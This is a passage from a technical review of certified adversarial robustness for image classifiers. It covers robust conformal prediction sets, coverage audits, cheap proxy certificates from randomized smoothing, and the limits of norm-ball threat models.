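In high dimensions, those perturbations can be extremely rare and extremely harmful. Suppose a score changes linearly with a CIFAR image, which has 3,072 values. A perturbation along the gradient has the largest effect possible for its length, while one in a random direction typically has about 1/55 of that effect. The chance that a random direction has even half of the full effect is below one in 10^190. A defender who samples perturbations at random is therefore very unlikely to find one as harmful as those that PGD finds in a few steps.

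Randomized smoothing also uses random noise, but the defender adds it, and the attacker can choose any perturbation within the budget. Smoothing can therefore protect against a deliberate attack, which this guarantee cannot do.

### Keeping ordinary sets and auditing them

The defender can also leave the ordinary sets alone and prove how badly they could fail. Massena and colleagues do this with an audit:

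1. Compute the ordinary threshold q from clean calibration data.
2. Take m further labelled examples, independent of the calibration set, and compute an upper bound s_high on each true label's score over the ball of radius ε.
3. Count the share of examples with s_high ≤ q. No attack within the budget can remove the true label from these examples' sets.
4. Subtract an allowance for sampling error, using exact binomial confidence limits.

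The result is a lower limit on coverage under any attack with budget ε. This uses the same upper bounds on the scores as VRCP-C, but to calculate how far coverage can fall rather than to raise the threshold. Loose bounds make the limit more pessimistic. Using lower bounds on the scores in the same way gives an upper limit on coverage.

The limits hold for every ε at once, with probability at least 1−δ over the choice of the m examples. This is possible because the share of protected examples can only fall as ε grows. Massena and colleagues prove the limits at m−1 well-chosen values of ε, allowing each a failure probability of δ/(2m−2). Between neighboring values, true coverage changes by at most 1/m. Their appendix includes this extra 1/m, but the theorem in the main text omits it, a difference of 0.02 percentage points with 5,000 examples.

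The allowance for sampling error matters more. If 85% of 5,000 examples are protected at some budget and δ is 0.0001, the proved coverage is about 82%.

Using separate examples corrects a mistake that Massena and colleagues found in the guarantees of Gendler and colleagues and Zargarbashi and colleagues, who counted protected examples in the calibration set itself. Suppose coverage under attack averages 80% over all calibration sets. If 83% of the examples in one calibration set happen to be protected, counting them would wrongly give a guarantee of 83% coverage. The audit instead treats the calibration set as fixed and estimates the coverage of its threshold from fresh data.

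With a single Lipschitz constant, the audit takes very little compute. If a score can rise by at most L per unit of distance, an example is protected up to a budget of (q − S)/L, where S is its clean score. One run of the network per example therefore gives the whole curve of coverage against the budget ε. With a verifier, the defender has to recompute the bounds for each budget, or search for the largest budget at which each example is protected.

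Massena and colleagues compared Lipschitz bounds with CROWN on CIFAR-10, using 3,000 calibration examples, 5,000 audit examples and 20 random draws. The Lipschitz bounds gave less pessimistic limits. But they ran CROWN on a small network built for verification and computed the Lipschitz bounds on a network trained for them, so the result doesn't show which method gives tighter bounds on the same network. On CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ImageNet, they could compute only the Lipschitz limits.

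An audit suits a defender who expects attacks to be rare and wants small sets the rest of the time, but needs to know how far coverage could fall under attack. It doesn't restore 90% coverage. If the audit's lower limit on worst-case coverage is unacceptable, the defender can raise the threshold and audit again on fresh examples. Running a real attack such as PGD also gives an upper limit on worst-case coverage.

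### A cheap check with a controlled error rate

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi et al., November 2026) gives up certainty about individual inputs. Its proxy certificates apply to a classifier's predicted label, not a conformal set. The check approves an input if it estimates that no attack has changed the prediction. A false approval is an approved input whose prediction an attack did change. An approved prediction can still be wrong, because the network may have misclassified the clean image too.

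The usual smoothing certificate needs about 2,000 runs of the network per image. The proxy adds noise to the image once and approves the predicted label if the network's confidence in it exceeds a cut-off λ. The defender chooses λ on a few hundred clean images, which need no labels:

1. Run the expensive certificate on each calibration image. Only images it fails to certify can lead to false approvals.
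2. For a trial value of λ, count the uncertified images that the proxy approves, add one, and divide by n+1.
3. Choose the lowest λ for which this share is at most down(α), the smoothing limit that allows for the attacker's perturbation.

The rate of false approvals is then at most α for any attack within the budget, averaged over inputs, calibration sets and noise. With α = 5% and noise of σ = 0.5, the false approval rate allowed during calibration is 2.97% for an ℓ2 budget of 0.12, but only 0.41% for a budget of 0.5.

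The main ImageNet test used a ResNet-50, a perturbation budget of 0.14 and α = 5%. In the fallback version, the computationally heavy certificate runs only when the proxy rejects an image.

| Check | Images approved | Approved without a valid certificate | Network runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing certificate | 70.06% | 0% | 2,000 |
| Proxy alone | 56.11% | 2.29% | 51 |
| Proxy with fallback | 72.35% | 2.29% | 829 |

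The proxy takes one run, and the other 50 are used to choose the label. The fallback version approves more images than the smoothing certificate only because it adds the proxy's 2.29% of unsupported approvals. Not all of those are real failures, since an image without a certificate may still be robust.

The proxy alone approved and correctly classified 48.5% of images, and the smoothing certificate reached 56.1%. Zargarbashi and colleagues cite 41.2% for LipNeXt-2B, a recent Lipschitz network that needs one run in total and whose guarantee holds for every certified image. The proxy's advantage shrinks at larger budgets. At a budget of 0.5, it approved 29% of images, compared with 55% for smoothing, and at 0.75, calibration failed on this network.

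Its errors are also uneven across classes. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.12, about 12% of approved cat and deer images had no valid certificate, compared with under 4% of ships. Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend the method where a small error rate is acceptable, such as auditing large data sets or choosing which queries to run through the more computationally intensive check.

### Whether an average guarantee needs a proof at every point

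Robust coverage allows the prediction set to miss the true answer for 10% of examples, but a verifier proves that its bounds hold at every point of every perturbation ball. This can seem like more certainty than the final guarantee requires.

The guarantee has to hold for the worst perturbation because the attacker controls the perturbation. An average over examples is enough because, by assumption, the attacker doesn't control which examples arrive. The guarantee can therefore allow a few examples to fail and still protect against the attacker, but it would lose that protection if it covered only a typical perturbation.

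A bound that occasionally fails can still support a coverage guarantee if the failure rate is known and the attacker can't influence it. Smoothing methods meet both conditions because they use fresh random noise, and they make up for the failures with a slightly higher coverage target. A bound based on a list of attacks has no known failure rate, because no one knows how often an unlisted attack would do better.

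Marginal coverage therefore doesn't require a proof at every point. With VRCP-I, such a proof also protects each group, which gives a defender who cares about cats as well as ships a reason to use it. VRCP-C uses the same kind of proof but guarantees only average coverage, so smoothing is a closer substitute for VRCP-C than for VRCP-I.

All of these guarantees weaken if the attacker can choose the example. With 90% coverage, the prediction set for about one clean image in ten omits the true label. An attacker with labelled photographs and access to the system could find such an image after about ten tries, without perturbing anything.

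### What norm balls leave out

Cullen and colleagues point out that rotations and shifts of an image are unlikely to fall within the usual norm-based budgets. A shift leaves the picture looking the same but changes most pixel values. If neighbouring values in a CIFAR image typically differ by 0.05, a one-pixel shift has an ℓ2 length of about 2.8, more than 90 times the budget of 0.03 in the VRCP experiments. A ball large enough to include the shift would also include many far more damaging changes, so the prediction sets would be useless.

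Their main objection is that a certificate for a predicted label doesn't show whether the input has been attacked. It proves that the prediction stays the same near the received input, but an attacked image with a wrong prediction can have a certificate too. Robust conformal sets avoid this problem when the attack stays within the perturbation budget, because their guarantee concerns the true label and allows for an altered input. Beyond the budget the guarantee no longer applies, so an image moved by twice the budget can produce a set with one wrong label, which looks exactly like a confident answer on a clean image.

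Cullen and colleagues also warn that attackers can use published certificates to search for adversarial examples, and recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. VRCP's guarantee doesn't depend on secrecy for perturbations within the budget, but details of the bounds might help an attacker find a larger perturbation that works.

The VRCP proofs hold for any set of possible changes, not only a norm ball, as long as the bounds on the scores over that set are sound. If the attacker can shift an image by up to two whole pixels horizontally and vertically, there are 25 versions of it. The defender can run the network on all 25 for each calibration example and set the threshold from each example's highest score, without a verifier. Here VRCP-C and recalibration on known attacks are the same method, because the list of attacks is complete. Rotations have infinitely many possible angles,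 but the angle is the only number that varies, so a verifier could divide its range into small intervals and bound the scores on each.
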